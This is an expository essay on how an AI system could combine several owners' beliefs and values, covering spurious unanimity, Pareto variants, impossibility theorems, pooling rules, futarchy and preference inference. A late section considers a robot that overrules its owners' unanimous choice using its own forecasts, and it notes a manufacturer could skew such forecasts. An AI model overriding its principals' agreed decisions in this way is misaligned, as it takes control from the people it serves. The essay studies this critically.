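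In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*. He objects that the Pareto principle applies equally whether people share their reasons or agree only on the choice. In the duel, at least one of the two men votes in favour because of an error, and he would withdraw his vote if he knew. The vote stays unanimous only because nobody knows which of them is wrong. A memorial article, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident, and the cake bet has the same structure.

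### Telling bets apart from useful deals

Some agreements between people whose beliefs differ should still count. Alice and Bob disagreed about rain, but they both had good reason to prefer the plan of checking the sky before laying the table. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed respecting unanimity only on choices where people agree about the relevant probabilities, so under their proposal Alice and Bob's agreement would not support that plan.

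Gilboa and colleagues later proposed a more permissive rule, *no-betting Pareto dominance*. One option dominates another if everyone affected prefers it given their own beliefs, and if there is also a single set of probabilities, not necessarily held by anyone, under which they would all prefer it.

Checking the sky passes this test, because if Bob shared Alice's forecast, both would still prefer it to using the garden regardless. Gilboa and colleagues' own example is a start-up whose founder gives it a 90% chance of success. She isn't willing to risk $1 million of her own money, so an investor who gives it only a 30% chance puts up the money in return for half of the profit. Both would still want this deal if the investor shared the founder's forecast, so it doesn't depend on their disagreement.

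No shared forecast makes the cake bet better for both Alice and Bob than cutting the cake in half, because Alice gains only if the probability of red is above 2/3 and Bob gains only if it is below 1/3.

The rule leans towards allowing trades, because any shared probabilities will do, even ones that everybody involved rejects. In another example from Gilboa and colleagues, Amy and Bruce both want a deal, but a shared forecast could make it good for both only if it rated one event more likely than another. Neither thinks that event is more likely, yet the rule allows the deal. Gilboa and colleagues defend this by arguing that when people disagree, some of them must be wrong, so all of them may be. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue that the rule may still be too narrow for people who are not Bayesians.

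Failing the test doesn't make the bet worse than splitting the cake equally, either. The equal split can't dominate the bet, because Alice and Bob each prefer the bet given their own beliefs. A designer who adopts this rule no longer has to shift the weights, but the rule gives no reason to keep them fixed.

Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, consider a stricter rule, under which each person must also expect the deal to be good for everybody else. They imagine a father whose daughter asks him about a bet. He tells her that if she is right, she is taking advantage of the other person's mistake. By Alice's forecast, the cake bet is worth 27 to her and 3 to Bob. Each would have had 20 if they had cut the cake, so she expects to gain 7 and Bob to lose 17.

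This rule also excludes some deals that look harmless. Suppose a founder is willing to work sixteen hours a day for three years, and her investor expects to make money but thinks her chance of success is too low to justify the work. The rule excludes the deal because he would tell his own daughter not to make that choice.

### Adding up the results under every forecast

*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) begins with a story about two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, who argued over whether a pillow contained natural down or polyester. Each was 90% sure that he was right, so they agreed to bet $100. They could settle the bet only by cutting the pillow open, and the winner would have to pay $50 for a new one. Each expected to make $35. But the $100 would only pass from one to the other, and replacing the pillow would leave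 them $50 poorer between them.

Brunnermeier and colleagues turn this into a *belief-neutral* test. An onlooker adds up everyone's expected utility under one shared set of probabilities, then repeats the sum for every set that lies between the beliefs people hold. One option is better than another if its total is never lower and is higher at least once. The equal split passes this test against the cake bet, because its total is 40 rather than 30 at every chance of red from 10% to 90%.

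These totals count Alice and Bob equally. If either had more than about 71% of the weight, the test would no longer rank the two options, because the bet would score higher under some forecasts and lower under others.

Brunnermeier and colleagues also have a version that needs no weights. It classes an option as inefficient if, under each shared forecast, some alternative would be better for one person and no worse for anyone else. The alternative can differ from one forecast to the next. If red has a 90% chance, the cake bet is worth 27 to Alice and 3 to Bob. The robot could instead ignore the colour and hold a lottery with an 80% chance that Alice gets the whole cake and a 20% chance that they split it. That is worth 28 to Alice and 4 to Bob. For every chance of red between 10% and 90%, some plan that ignores the colour is better for both than the bet, so the bet is inefficient.

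The belief-neutral test settles more cases than the no-betting rule, but it rests on more assumptions. Brunnermeier and colleagues suppose that the onlooker knows some people's beliefs to be distorted, for instance by overconfidence, and they set aside disagreements that come from different priors. Critch and Russell's principals disagree because their priors differ. Gilboa and colleagues' argument applies more directly to these principals, because it concerns perfectly rational people.

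Brunnermeier and colleagues accept that their test is paternalistic. A manufacturer who built it into a robot would overrule two owners who agree. The test can also fail to give an answer. If one of the economists had been 90% sure that the pillow was poisonous, and removing the pillow from circulation would be worth $100 to the public, the total for cutting it open would be positive under his beliefs and negative under the other economist's.

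### When the alternative is a fight

Critch defends bets of this kind by asking what happens without a deal. He writes that if the parties would rather have separate machines, it is moot whose values a shared machine ought to serve.

In the cake example, this defence looks weak at first. Suppose Alice and Bob are each certain to get something worth 22 if they make no deal. Both would then turn down half a cake but accept the bet. Under any shared forecast, though, the bet is worth 30 to them in total and going their separate ways is worth 44, so they would do better without the robot.

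The defence is much stronger when the alternative to agreement is a fight. Suppose the winner of a fight between Alice and Bob gets the whole cake, each is 90% sure of winning, and each loses 3 by fighting. Each expects 0.9 × 30 − 3 = 24 from the fight, so both turn down an equal split. Both would accept the bet on the colour, which they value at 27. The bet is also a real improvement, because under any shared forecast it gives them 30 in total and the fight gives them only 24. It therefore passes every test against the fight that it failed against an equal split.

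| Choice | Do both prefer it by their own beliefs? | Could both gain under some shared forecast? | Does each expect the other to gain? | Is the total higher under every forecast between theirs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the sky instead of using the garden regardless | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Betting on the colour instead of cutting the cake | yes | no | no | no |
| Betting on the colour instead of fighting | yes | yes | yes | yes |

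Rival AI developers who each expect to win a race are in a similar position to the duellists. A deal that includes a bet may be the only one they would all sign, even if a plain compromise would have a higher total. One can therefore accept Mongin's whole argument about spurious unanimity and still want some bets in the contract, because the parties' confidence in their alternatives to a deal may be just as spurious.

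Critch described the result to Filan in 2020 as a trade-off between fairness and cooperation. He thought that Harsanyi's fixed weights miss some opportunities to cooperate, but also that a designer should add fairness as a constraint. He didn't claim to know the right balance. When Filan asked how the work could make the world worse, Critch described a scenario he considered unlikely, in which somebody simply runs the formula. People would agree to a plan that looked wonderful given their own beliefs, and those with mistaken beliefs would lose badly.

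Critch and Russell call fixed weights suboptimal from the principals' perspective. This does not settle whether anyone else should approve of what the principals agree to.

### Who ends up without influence

Small forecasting errors can cause a person to lose nearly all influence over what the robot does. Suppose, as before, that it rains at 70% of lunches, and that Alice says 70% every day while Bob says 60%. If they start with equal weights, after a year of daily lunches Alice's odds against Bob will typically have grown to about 2,650 to 1. The robot now gives almost no weight to what Bob wants for dinner because his rain forecasts were ten percentage points off. This happens even if his forecasts did no harm and nobody cared about the weather.

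People with less education or worse sources of information are the most likely to lose in this way. Critch told Filan that he didn't want huge numbers of people, or whole value systems, to end up without a say in what AI does. He compared the problem to the stock market, which in his view gives a lot of resources to whoever is good at predicting it. Filan replied that someone who knows nothing about individual companies can still buy a fund that tracks the whole market.

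Bob could protect himself in a similar way by coming to believe Alice's forecasts, which would stop his weight from shrinking. But he has to work out whom to believe, which is hard for someone with little information, and agreeing with her won't restore the weight he has already lost.

Critch would prefer people to share what they know, perhaps with a small reward for whoever had the information first. They don't have to agree completely, since Alice would rather cut the cake once she is less than two thirds sure of red. Filan pointed out that sharing everything would take a lot of effort, and that some knowledge, such as how a person tends to come across in conversation, may be impossible to share.

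Someone who expects to gain more say by predicting better also has a reason to hide what they know. Critch used his interview with Filan as an example. If the recording service mistreated people's data, and Filan knew this but Critch didn't, Critch would have agreed to take part only because he was mistaken about the service. Critch agreed with Filan that an AI that literally rewarded people for what they knew would encourage insider trading or deception, and that the arrangement would be unstable.

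Outsiders can profit from the disagreement too. Gilboa and colleagues prove that if people accept a trade that no shared forecast could justify, a bookmaker who knows their utilities can design further bets that some of them will take and that guarantee the bookmaker a profit. In the cake example, Alice and Bob would each pay the robot's manufacturer a fee worth almost 7 to settle their bet. That would leave them with little more than 16 between them, compared with the 40 they could have had by cutting the cake themselves.

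The loser may also break the deal once their prospects collapse, as the losing principal's did on the frozen lake. If Alice and Bob can see this coming, the bet is worth less to both of them. If the loser might ruin the cake out of spite, each values the bet at 27 times the probability that the cake isn't ruined. When the chance of a ruined cake is above about 26%, they would both rather split the cake.

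### Whether knowing the facts makes someone's values better

None of this implies that Alice's wishes are better than Bob's. If the robot is settling a bet, her extra weight is only her winnings. Critch calls his other reading of the hidden coin moral realism, the view that moral questions have objectively right answers. On that reading, a red cake would be evidence that the robot ought to pursue Alice's goals, though Critch finds the reading a bit unnatural.

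The conclusion depends entirely on using one coin for both questions. Suppose the robot imagines two separate coins, one for facts and one for values. Seeing a red cake still makes it 90% confident in Alice's forecasts, but it stays 50% confident in her values. Giving her the whole cake then scores 15 and cutting it in half scores 20, so the robot cuts it. The robot would give her the whole cake only if it started out more than 71% sure that whoever is right about the colour is also right about values, and there is no obvious reason to believe that in this example.

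A link between accurate prediction and say over values seems more plausible when people want something because of what they believe. If Bob wants a vegetable garden only because he thinks it will save money, the grocery bills could prove him wrong. But Gayer and colleagues point out that somebody who prefers apples because she thinks they are healthier differs from others in beliefs rather than tastes. In Bob's case, a robot can forecast the garden's savings more accurately without giving his other wishes less weight. One might still argue that people who understand the world well tend to have better values, but that would need evidence about people, which the theorem does not provide.

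### A floor under each person's weight

A designer could allow some betting but keep each person's weight from falling below a fixed minimum. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a red cake reduces Bob's weight to 10%. The robot gives Alice the whole cake whenever her weight is more than two thirds, so a minimum below one third doesn't change this decision. A minimum above one third makes the robot cut every cake in half. This lowers the utility Alice and Bob each expect, by their own forecasts, by 7. By any shared forecast, it raises their total expected utility from 30 to 40.

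The same floor would backfire if Alice and Bob were ready to fight. Each values half a cake at 20 and the fight at 24, so neither would sign the deal. With a floor of 30%, the robot would still settle the bet and both would sign.

A low floor is more useful over many decisions. With 20% of the weight, Bob gets his way whenever he has more than four times as much at stake as Alice. Without a floor, he would need about 2,650 times as much at stake after the year of lunches. The floor also lets him recover sooner. If Alice and Bob swap forecasts at the end of the year, so that he is now the accurate one, his weight typically matches hers after about 64 lunches instead of another 365. For this to work, the robot has to apply the floor to the weights it carries forward, not only to the ones it uses for today's decision.

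The floor has to be lower when there are more people, since a hundred owners can't all be guaranteed more than 1%. The floor also conflicts with what the owners want in advance. If Alice and Bob could vote on a floor of more than a third before seeing the cake, both would vote against it, because each expects the other to need it. A designer who keeps the floor anyway has to give up the premise that the robot should do whatever both of them prefer.

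## Pooling forecasts and values separately

If the robot doesn't always have to do what Alice and Bob both prefer, its designer can try a simpler design. The robot merges their probabilities into one forecast and their utilities into one objective, then takes the action with the highest expected score. The designer can then give Alice most of the weight in the forecast because she has a good record of predicting the weather, while still giving Bob's preferences half the weight in deciding where they eat.

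The drawback is that the robot will sometimes refuse what both of them ask for. Suppose a project would give Alice +10 in state s and −20 in state t, and would give Bob the reverse. Alice gives s a probability of 80%, so she expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = +4. Bob gives t a probability of 80%, so he also expects +4, and both want the project. But in either state one of them gains 10 and the other loses 20, for a total of −10. A robot that adds up their utilities will therefore reject the project whatever pooled forecast it uses.

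To see where the robot differs from its owners, suppose it averages their two forecasts. The expected total is then half the sum of these four numbers.

| | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|
| by Alice's forecast | +4 | −14 |
| by Bob's forecast | −14 | +4 |

Critch and Russell's rule uses only the two +4s, because it applies each person's forecast only to that person's own interests. Pooling also uses the other two numbers, which come from applying Alice's forecast to Bob's interests and Bob's forecast to Alice's interests.

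### The impossibility theorems

One might hope for a cleverer way of pooling that never clashes with unanimity. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, ruled this out for any procedure that meets four conditions:

1. The group maximises expected utility, using one set of probabilities and one utility function.
2. The group's probabilities depend only on the members' probabilities, and its utilities only on their utilities.
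3. If all the members have the same beliefs, the group adopts them.
4. The group's choice is always Pareto optimal.

The only procedures left are dictatorial ones, in which the group takes its beliefs from a single member.

Suppose the robot can place private bets, which affect one person and leave the other exactly as well off either way. If Bob wants a private bet, unanimity requires the robot to place it. Bob gives t 80%, so he would accept a bet that gains him 1 in t and loses him 3 in s, since he expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 from it. A robot that gave t only 70% would expect him to lose 0.2, and would refuse if it gave his utility any weight. To agree with Bob on every private bet, at any odds, the robot has to give t exactly 80%. To agree with Alice on hers, it has to give t exactly 20%. It can't do both, so it has to ignore either Alice or Bob completely.

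Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem concerns procedures, so it does not rule out a special rule for one particular family. In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) reached a similar result for a single group with fixed beliefs and utilities. He assumed that the members and the group all satisfy the axioms of Leonard Savage's theory, and that their probabilities are *nonatomic*, meaning that any event with a positive probability can be divided into less likely ones.

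In an earlier version of the paper, Mongin (1993) showed that *Pareto indifference*, which is half of Harsanyi's unanimity condition, is enough to cause trouble. It requires the group to be indifferent whenever every member is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant, and its probability of any event must be a weighted sum of the members' probabilities. Mongin described these two requirements together as overdetermined. Multiplying the two sums for Alice and Bob produces four terms, as in the table, but Pareto indifference allows only the two that multiply a person's forecast by that same person's utility. The other two must vanish, which happens only if one person supplies both the forecast and the objective.

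*Strong Pareto* adds the other half of Harsanyi's condition, that the group must adopt one member's preference when nobody objects. This rules out even dictatorship. If Alice is the dictator and doesn't care about one of Bob's private bets, the group doesn't care either, although strong Pareto requires it to side with Bob.

Mongin's theorems assume that the members' probabilities or utilities are *affinely independent*, which means that no member's can be written as a weighted combination of the others', plus a constant in the case of utilities. If Carol's forecast were the exact average of Alice's and Bob's, other solutions might exist. People can also satisfy strong Pareto if they have independent utilities but identical beliefs, which is Harsanyi's case, or independent beliefs but identical utilities.

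A more radical way to avoid the conflict is to let the value of an outcome depend on the state in which it occurs, as an umbrella is worth more in the rain. Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, found that the conflict disappears if utilities can vary freely between states. But a person's choices then no longer reveal their probabilities. Somebody who bets on rain may think rain likely, or may have more use for money when it rains. Mongin thought that accepting this would defeat the purpose of the Bayesian approach, and when he added enough structure to determine the probabilities, impossibility results returned for some of the states. Critch and Russell's robot uses a version of this approach. After seeing a red cake, it acts as if Alice's pleasure mattered nine times as much as before relative to Bob's, so its objective depends on what it has seen.

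Vaguer beliefs do not help much either. Suppose Alice puts the chance of rain between 60% and 80%, Bob puts it between 70% and 90%, and each prefers one option to another only if it does at least as well under every probability in their range. Eric Danan and colleagues proved in 2016 that a planner can respect them both by using the probabilities in the overlap, from 70% to 80%, but the planner will then leave many options unranked. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, considered people who find some probabilities more plausible than others. For them, an option can do worse than another under an implausible probability without being ruled out, as long as it doesn't do too much worse. He proved that the planner still has to ignore somebody unless there is a probability that everyone considers most plausible. If Alice's best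 guess is 74% and Bob's is 76%, the planner has to ignore one of them even though their ranges overlap.

### Averaging probabilities or multiplying them

A robot that doesn't require unanimity still needs a formula for merging forecasts. *Linear pooling* takes a weighted average of people's probabilities. *Geometric pooling*, also called logarithmic pooling, raises each person's probability for an outcome to the power of that person's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the products so that they add up to one across all outcomes. With two people, equal weights and two outcomes, the pooled odds are the square root of the product of their odds.

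These rules behave differently when evidence arrives. Suppose Alice gives rain a 90% chance and Bob gives it 50%, and then both learn something that favours rain by 4 to 1. The robot can pool their forecasts and then update the result, or it can let each of them update and then pool the new forecasts.

| | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 70%, which becomes 90.3% | 97.3% and 80%, which average 88.6% |
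| Geometric | 75%, which becomes 92.3% | 97.3% and 80%, which pool to 92.3% |

With geometric pooling, Alice's odds of 9 to 1 and Bob's of 1 to 1 pool to 3 to 1. Evidence that multiplies the odds by 4 then raises this to 12 to 1. If Alice and Bob update first, their odds are 36 to 1 and 4 to 1, which also pool to 12 to 1. Statisticians call a pooling rule *externally Bayesian* if it gives the same result whether people update before or after pooling.

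The gap under linear pooling could matter even though it looks small. If the robot moves lunch indoors only when rain is at least 90% likely, anyone who controls whether it receives information about the sky before or after pooling can decide where everybody eats.

Linear pooling fails here because it keeps the weights fixed. Suppose a dark sky appears before 80% of wet lunches and 20% of dry ones. Alice's beliefs implied a 74% chance of that sky, and Bob's implied 50%. If the robot adjusts their weights in proportion to these probabilities, Alice's weight rises to about 60% and the new average forecast is 90.3%, the same as if the robot had pooled the forecasts before seeing the sky. The multiplicative weights algorithm makes this adjustment when it uses log loss and a learning rate of 1, so linear pooling works well for a robot that keeps a running record. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian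 Aggregation*, notes that a robot can't fix the problem by calculating the weights from people's current beliefs alone.

Geometric pooling has its own defect, which is that the probability it gives an event can depend on how finely the outcomes are divided. Suppose Alice gives dry weather 50%, light rain 40% and heavy rain 10%, while Bob gives them 50%, 10% and 40%. Both put the chance of some rain at 50%. If the robot pools only "rain" and "dry" geometrically, it also gets 50%. If it pools all three outcomes, it gets a 44% chance of rain, which neither Alice nor Bob believes. Linear pooling gives 50% either way. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026), which pools language models' forecasts by how much each model bets, attributes this consistency to logarithmic (geometric) pooling, but the example shows that it belongs to linear pooling.

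Dietrich's defence is that an ideal reasoner would work with the finest possible list of outcomes from the start. He also points out that people's probabilities tend to shift when they see a more detailed list, which changes the result of even a linear pool.

Linear and geometric pooling also treat zero probabilities differently. Suppose a lost key must be in the kitchen, the hall or the garage. Alice has searched the kitchen, so she gives the hall and the garage 50% each. Bob has searched the hall, so he gives the kitchen and the garage 50% each. If neither of them missed it, the key is in the garage. Geometric pooling gives the garage 100%, because one zero is enough to rule out a place, whereas linear pooling still gives the kitchen and the hall 25% each. But if Alice overlooked the key in the kitchen, her zero rules the kitchen out anyway, and the robot will never look there, however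 sure Bob is that she missed it.

Neither rule is right when people have independent clues. Suppose that the chance of rain starts at 50%, Alice and Bob each see a different clue, and each clue points the right way 80% of the time. If both say 80%, both pools give 80%, but the correct answer is 94%, because each clue multiplies the odds of rain by 4. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) summarises a general version of this result, which statisticians proved in 2010. Under stated conditions, a linear pool of differing forecasts is too cautious even if each forecaster is perfectly calibrated, meaning that events they give an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. The paper also notes that studies of language models mostly compare voting with kinds of linear pooling, and usually do not model how much the models' answers depend on each other.

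The best formula depends on what the forecasters know and how they learned it. If they have seen the same evidence and interpret it differently, geometric pooling is a reasonable choice. If each has separate evidence, the robot should ask for that evidence, or multiply the odds and correct for any overlap. The choice of formula doesn't affect how much weight the robot should give to Bob's enjoyment of lunch.

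### How much unanimity can be rescued

The impossibility theorems assume that the group must respect every unanimous preference, including spurious ones that rest on contradictory beliefs. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) weakens that requirement and derives a workable rule. It defines a *lottery* as an option whose results depend only on events to which everybody gives the same probability. Under its *restricted Pareto condition*, if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the group must be too. This condition doesn't oblige the robot to accept Alice and Bob's project, because they disagree about s.

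They prove that the condition holds exactly when the group's utility is a linear combination of the members' utilities and its probabilities are a linear combination of the members' probabilities. The utilities combine this way because Harsanyi's theorem applies directly to lotteries. More surprisingly, a condition about agreed probabilities also determines how to merge the disputed ones.

The proof begins with an event that everybody thinks has a 50% chance. Suppose the group gave it more than 50%, and take two prizes, one of which the group prefers. One lottery gives the better prize if the event happens and the worse one if it doesn't, and a second lottery does the reverse. Every member is indifferent between the lotteries, because each member sees an even chance of either prize in both. The group would prefer the first lottery, which the condition forbids, so the group must also give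 the event a 50% chance. Since probabilities are nonatomic, events exist with every probability between 0 and 1, and the proof uses this to extend the result from events that everyone gives a 50% chance to a linear formula for all events.

The theorem puts few limits on the weights. The weights on beliefs must add up to one, but they need not be related to the weights on utilities. The condition also allows a dictator, and even negative weights, unless one adds stronger requirements. Gilboa and colleagues cared about the result partly for a political reason. They feared that if aggregation were impossible, a ruling party might feel excused from trying to represent everybody.

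Their restricted condition can still require the robot to follow an agreement that exists only because each person lacks information the other has. In the search for the key, Alice and Bob each think there is a 50% chance that it is in the garage, so each is indifferent between a bet on the garage and a bet on a fair coin. The condition then requires the robot to be indifferent too, although both would choose the bet on the garage if they shared what they know. Mongin and Pivato call this *complementary ignorance*.

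Dietrich therefore requires the group to respect unanimity only when its members agree about every probability. He combines this condition with three others: the group maximises expected utility, it updates by Bayes' rule when everybody learns something, and small changes in the members' attitudes don't make the group's attitudes jump. He proves that a rule meets all four conditions exactly when it pools utilities linearly and beliefs geometrically. The result assumes that there is at least one state everyone considers possible and that the number of states is not two.

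The updating requirement forces the group to pool beliefs geometrically. Suppose everyone learns that either s or t is true. The group's odds between s and t should then depend only on the members' odds between those two states, and updating must leave the odds unchanged. For each member and for the group, the odds of s against a third state, r, are the odds of s against t multiplied by the odds of t against r. The formula that turns the members' odds into the group's must therefore preserve multiplication, and the only continuous formulas that do so raise each member's odds to a fixed power and multiply the results. Unanimity makes the powers add up to one. With only two states this argument doesn't apply, and other formulas, including linear pooling, also meet the updating requirement.

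The result still holds if only one person learns that something is impossible, provided that everybody's beliefs have some weight. Weaker evidence loses some of its effect when only one person has it. If only Alice sees the sky that favours rain by 4 to 1, the pooled odds double instead of quadrupling, because her beliefs have half the weight and the change in the logarithm of the odds is therefore halved. The robot would do better to ask her what she saw.

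Dietrich conjectures that a rule can meet both his requirements and the 2004 condition only if one person supplies all the beliefs. A designer who accepts the conjecture has to decide whether stable plans or agreed probabilities matter more. The case for stable plans is strong for a machine that acts many times and keeps learning.

Neither theorem explains why an argument for adding up utilities should also dictate how to combine forecasts. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2024) argues that it shouldn't, because the group's beliefs are a matter of evidence and its values a matter of ethics. The paper uses events whose probabilities people nearly agree on, however much they disagree about everything else. Alice and Bob may have very different forecasts of tomorrow's temperature, but both will give a probability close to 10% to its sixth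 decimal digit being a 7, and their probabilities will be closer still for later digits. Pivato and Tchouante show that respecting unanimous preferences over gambles on such events, in the limit, is enough to make the group's objective a weighted sum of utilities, without restricting the group's forecast.

Pivato (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence*, reached a similar result for people who disagree about the laws behind a process that unfolds over time and who update as they watch it. His *eventual Pareto* principle requires the planner to share their unanimous preferences only when those preferences remain stable in the long run. Alice and Bob's support for the project fails this test if evidence about s and t keeps arriving, because whoever turns out to be wrong will eventually want to cancel it. If both of them prefer some other plan however much they learn,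 the planner has to prefer it too. Pivato proves that a planner who obeys this principle must be a utilitarian, with only a weak compatibility condition on the planner's beliefs.

A separate theorem by Pivato and Tchouante does limit the group's forecast. If the group must respect unanimous preferences about gambles with two possible results, where everyone agrees which result is better, its probabilities must be an average of the members' probabilities. This seems less natural in the lost key example, where every average of Alice's and Bob's forecasts gives a 50% chance that the key is in the garage. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) studies a related condition for groups that may keep several forecasts at once. It adds a condition under which every combination of the members' beliefs must count as one of the group's. A robot built this way could leave the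 choice to its owners when its forecasts point to different actions.

### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a form of government, *futarchy*, that applies the same division of labour to whole countries. He sums it up as "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Voters or their representatives define a numerical measure of national welfare. When somebody proposes a policy, speculators trade in two markets. The price in the first estimates what welfare will be if the policy goes ahead, and the price in the second estimates what it will be if it doesn't. The government adopts the policy if the first price is clearly higher, and the exchange refunds all bets in the market for the option the government didn't choose.

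People who forecast badly lose money under this system but keep their votes. That is close to what a critic of priority shifting would want, since accurate traders can gain influence over forecasts without gaining more say in what counts as welfare. The separation is imperfect because rich traders can use their winnings in politics, and people with little to invest have hardly any say over the forecast.

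The welfare measure causes more trouble. Voters have to agree on it before the markets open, so futarchy only works if the problem of combining values has already been solved. Anything the measure leaves out also has no effect on the decision. If Alice and Bob score lunches only by how dry everyone stays, the market will favor eating in the cellar even if nobody would enjoy it there.

The prices can also mislead, because a conditional forecast is not the same as the effect of a decision. Suppose Alice and Bob are considering a pump for that cellar, which has an even chance of being damp. If the cellar is damp, their welfare score is 6 with the pump and 3 without it. If it is dry, the score is 9 with the pump and 10 without it. On average, the pump raises the score from 6.5 to 7.5. But if traders expect the family to inspect the cellar and buy a pump only if it is damp, the price for "pump"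 will be 6 and the price for "no pump" will be 10. Anyone who takes the difference between these prices as the pump's effect will wrongly conclude that it does harm. One remedy is to decide a small share of cases by lottery and pay out bets only in those cases, so that the decision does not depend on whether the cellar is damp. The drawback is that the lottery will sometimes pick the worse option.

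Critics also worry about manipulation. If Bob cares enough about the outcome, he may push a price up even if he loses money doing it. Hanson answers that Bob's losses are someone else's profit, so they attract traders who know better. This is persuasive for a large market but much less so for a family of three. AI systems could supply the missing traders, and the 2026 paper on wagers between language models describes a platform of roughly this kind. However, models that share the same mistakes would not correct each other.

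Even when people bet honestly, prices can reflect their needs as well as their beliefs. Someone whose house stands by the river may bet on a flood as insurance, because money would be worth more to them after one. The price of a bet on a flood then overstates the flood's probability, for the same reason that umbrella-lovers' bets don't reliably reveal their beliefs in Mongin's analysis.

### A machine that uses its own forecasts

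A capable AI might use its owners' utilities but replace their forecasts with probabilities from its own analysis. Pivato's theorem comes close to describing such a planner. The idea is more plausible than it was in 2017, because AI forecasters already rival professionals on short-term questions.

The obvious objection to replacing people's forecasts with the robot's is that it is paternalistic. Suppose that Alice and Bob both put the chance of rain at 20%, and both value a dry garden lunch at 10, a soaked one at 0 and lunch indoors at 6. They both expect a value of 8 from the garden and ask to eat there. The robot puts the chance of rain at 70%, so it expects the garden to be worth only 3 to them and lays the table indoors. Their agreement isn't spurious, because they share both beliefs and values. The robot violates even Dietrich's minimal condition, which requires a group to accept what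 its members unanimously believe.

One reply is that Alice and Bob wanted a pleasant lunch, not the garden itself, and that the robot is pursuing that goal in the best way it knows, like a pilot who diverts around a storm the passengers can't see.

A better reply is that they may have agreed to this in advance. To them, the robot's forecast is one more observation, like the dark clouds. Suppose they believe that it predicts rain before 90% of wet lunches and 10% of dry ones. Given their initial 20% chance of rain, they would value following its advice at about 8.8, compared with 8 for using the garden regardless. If they then hear that it predicts rain, they raise their probability of rain to 69% and want to eat indoors too. The robot overrules only the opinion they held before hearing its forecast. They would prefer to follow its advice as long as they think it predicts more than about 73%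 of both wet and dry lunches correctly.

This reply fails if Alice and Bob don't trust the robot. If Alice thinks it forecasts well and Bob thinks it is guessing, they disagree about a fact, and the impossibility theorems apply to that disagreement too. A record of scored forecasts can show whether the robot predicts rain well, but it will be slow to do the same for questions that take decades to resolve. Bob may also have good reason for his doubts, because whoever controls the forecasts can influence the household's decisions without changing anybody's stated values. For example, a manufacturer that wanted to sell dining tables could make the robot predict drizzle. The robot should therefore have to publish its probabilities before it acts, let outsiders score them, and give its owners time to object.

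The robot can also forecast the weather correctly but misjudge what Alice and Bob value. Its case for moving everyone indoors assumes that a wet meal in the garden has a value of zero. If Alice and Bob asked for the garden because they like eating under an umbrella in the rain, a better forecast is no reason to overrule them.

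## Finding out what each person believes and wants

If the robot had known about the umbrella, it would have left Alice and Bob in the garden. Every rule so far assumes that the robot knows each person's probabilities and utilities. In practice, it has to infer them from what people do and what they tell it. The same behaviour can have many explanations, and people who know how the robot will use their answers may have good reasons to lie.

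### Why choices don't separate beliefs from values

Suppose the robot offers Alice small bets on tomorrow's weather, with slices of cake as the stakes. She is willing to risk up to two slices if it stays dry for each slice she would win if it rains. She may think rain is twice as likely as dry weather, or she may think both are equally likely but enjoy cake twice as much on a wet day.

| | Chance of rain | Value of a slice (wet / dry) | Chance × value if wet | Chance × value if dry |
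|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice expects rain | 2/3 | 1 / 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Alice likes cake more in the rain | 1/2 | 2 / 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

Her choices depend only on the ratio of the last two columns, which is 2 to 1 in both rows, so the robot cannot learn from bets of this kind which row describes her. Economists call her utility *state-dependent* if the second row is correct.

For a single decision, Critch and Russell's robot can ignore the difference, because its formula multiplies probability by utility. Picking the wrong row has the same effect as changing Alice's starting weight. The mistake is a bigger problem for a robot that pools forecasts separately. If Alice and Bob both put the chance of rain at 50%, but the robot estimates that Alice puts it at 67%, the average comes out at 58% instead of 50%.

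Over many decisions, the mistake also hurts Alice under Critch and Russell's rule. If it rains at half of all lunches, the robot will conclude that she forecasts badly. After 100 lunches, it will typically have cut her weight relative to Bob's by a factor of about 360, although her forecasts were perfect.

Asking someone for a forecast and scoring it doesn't automatically reveal what they believe. Suppose the robot takes cake from Alice in proportion to her Brier score, and she likes cake twice as much when it rains. Her best report is then a 67% chance of rain tomorrow, even though she believes it is 50%. The robot could instead settle the score next week, when tomorrow's weather should no longer affect how much she enjoys the cake. This assumption about her values is reasonable, but the robot can't confirm it from her bets alone.

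### Telling preferences from mistakes

People also forget things, plan badly and act out of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a *reward function*, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's errors and biases. A robot sees only the behaviour they produce together.

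Suppose Bob eats lunch indoors every day. At least three explanations fit perfectly.

| What Bob wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| to eat indoors | he picks what he wants most |
| to eat in the garden | he picks what he wants least |
| nothing in particular | he goes indoors whatever he wants |

Watching Bob for longer won't reveal what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the robot can already predict a person's behaviour perfectly in every situation. They show that any reward function is still compatible with that behaviour, because one can always define a planner that would produce the behaviour from that reward function.

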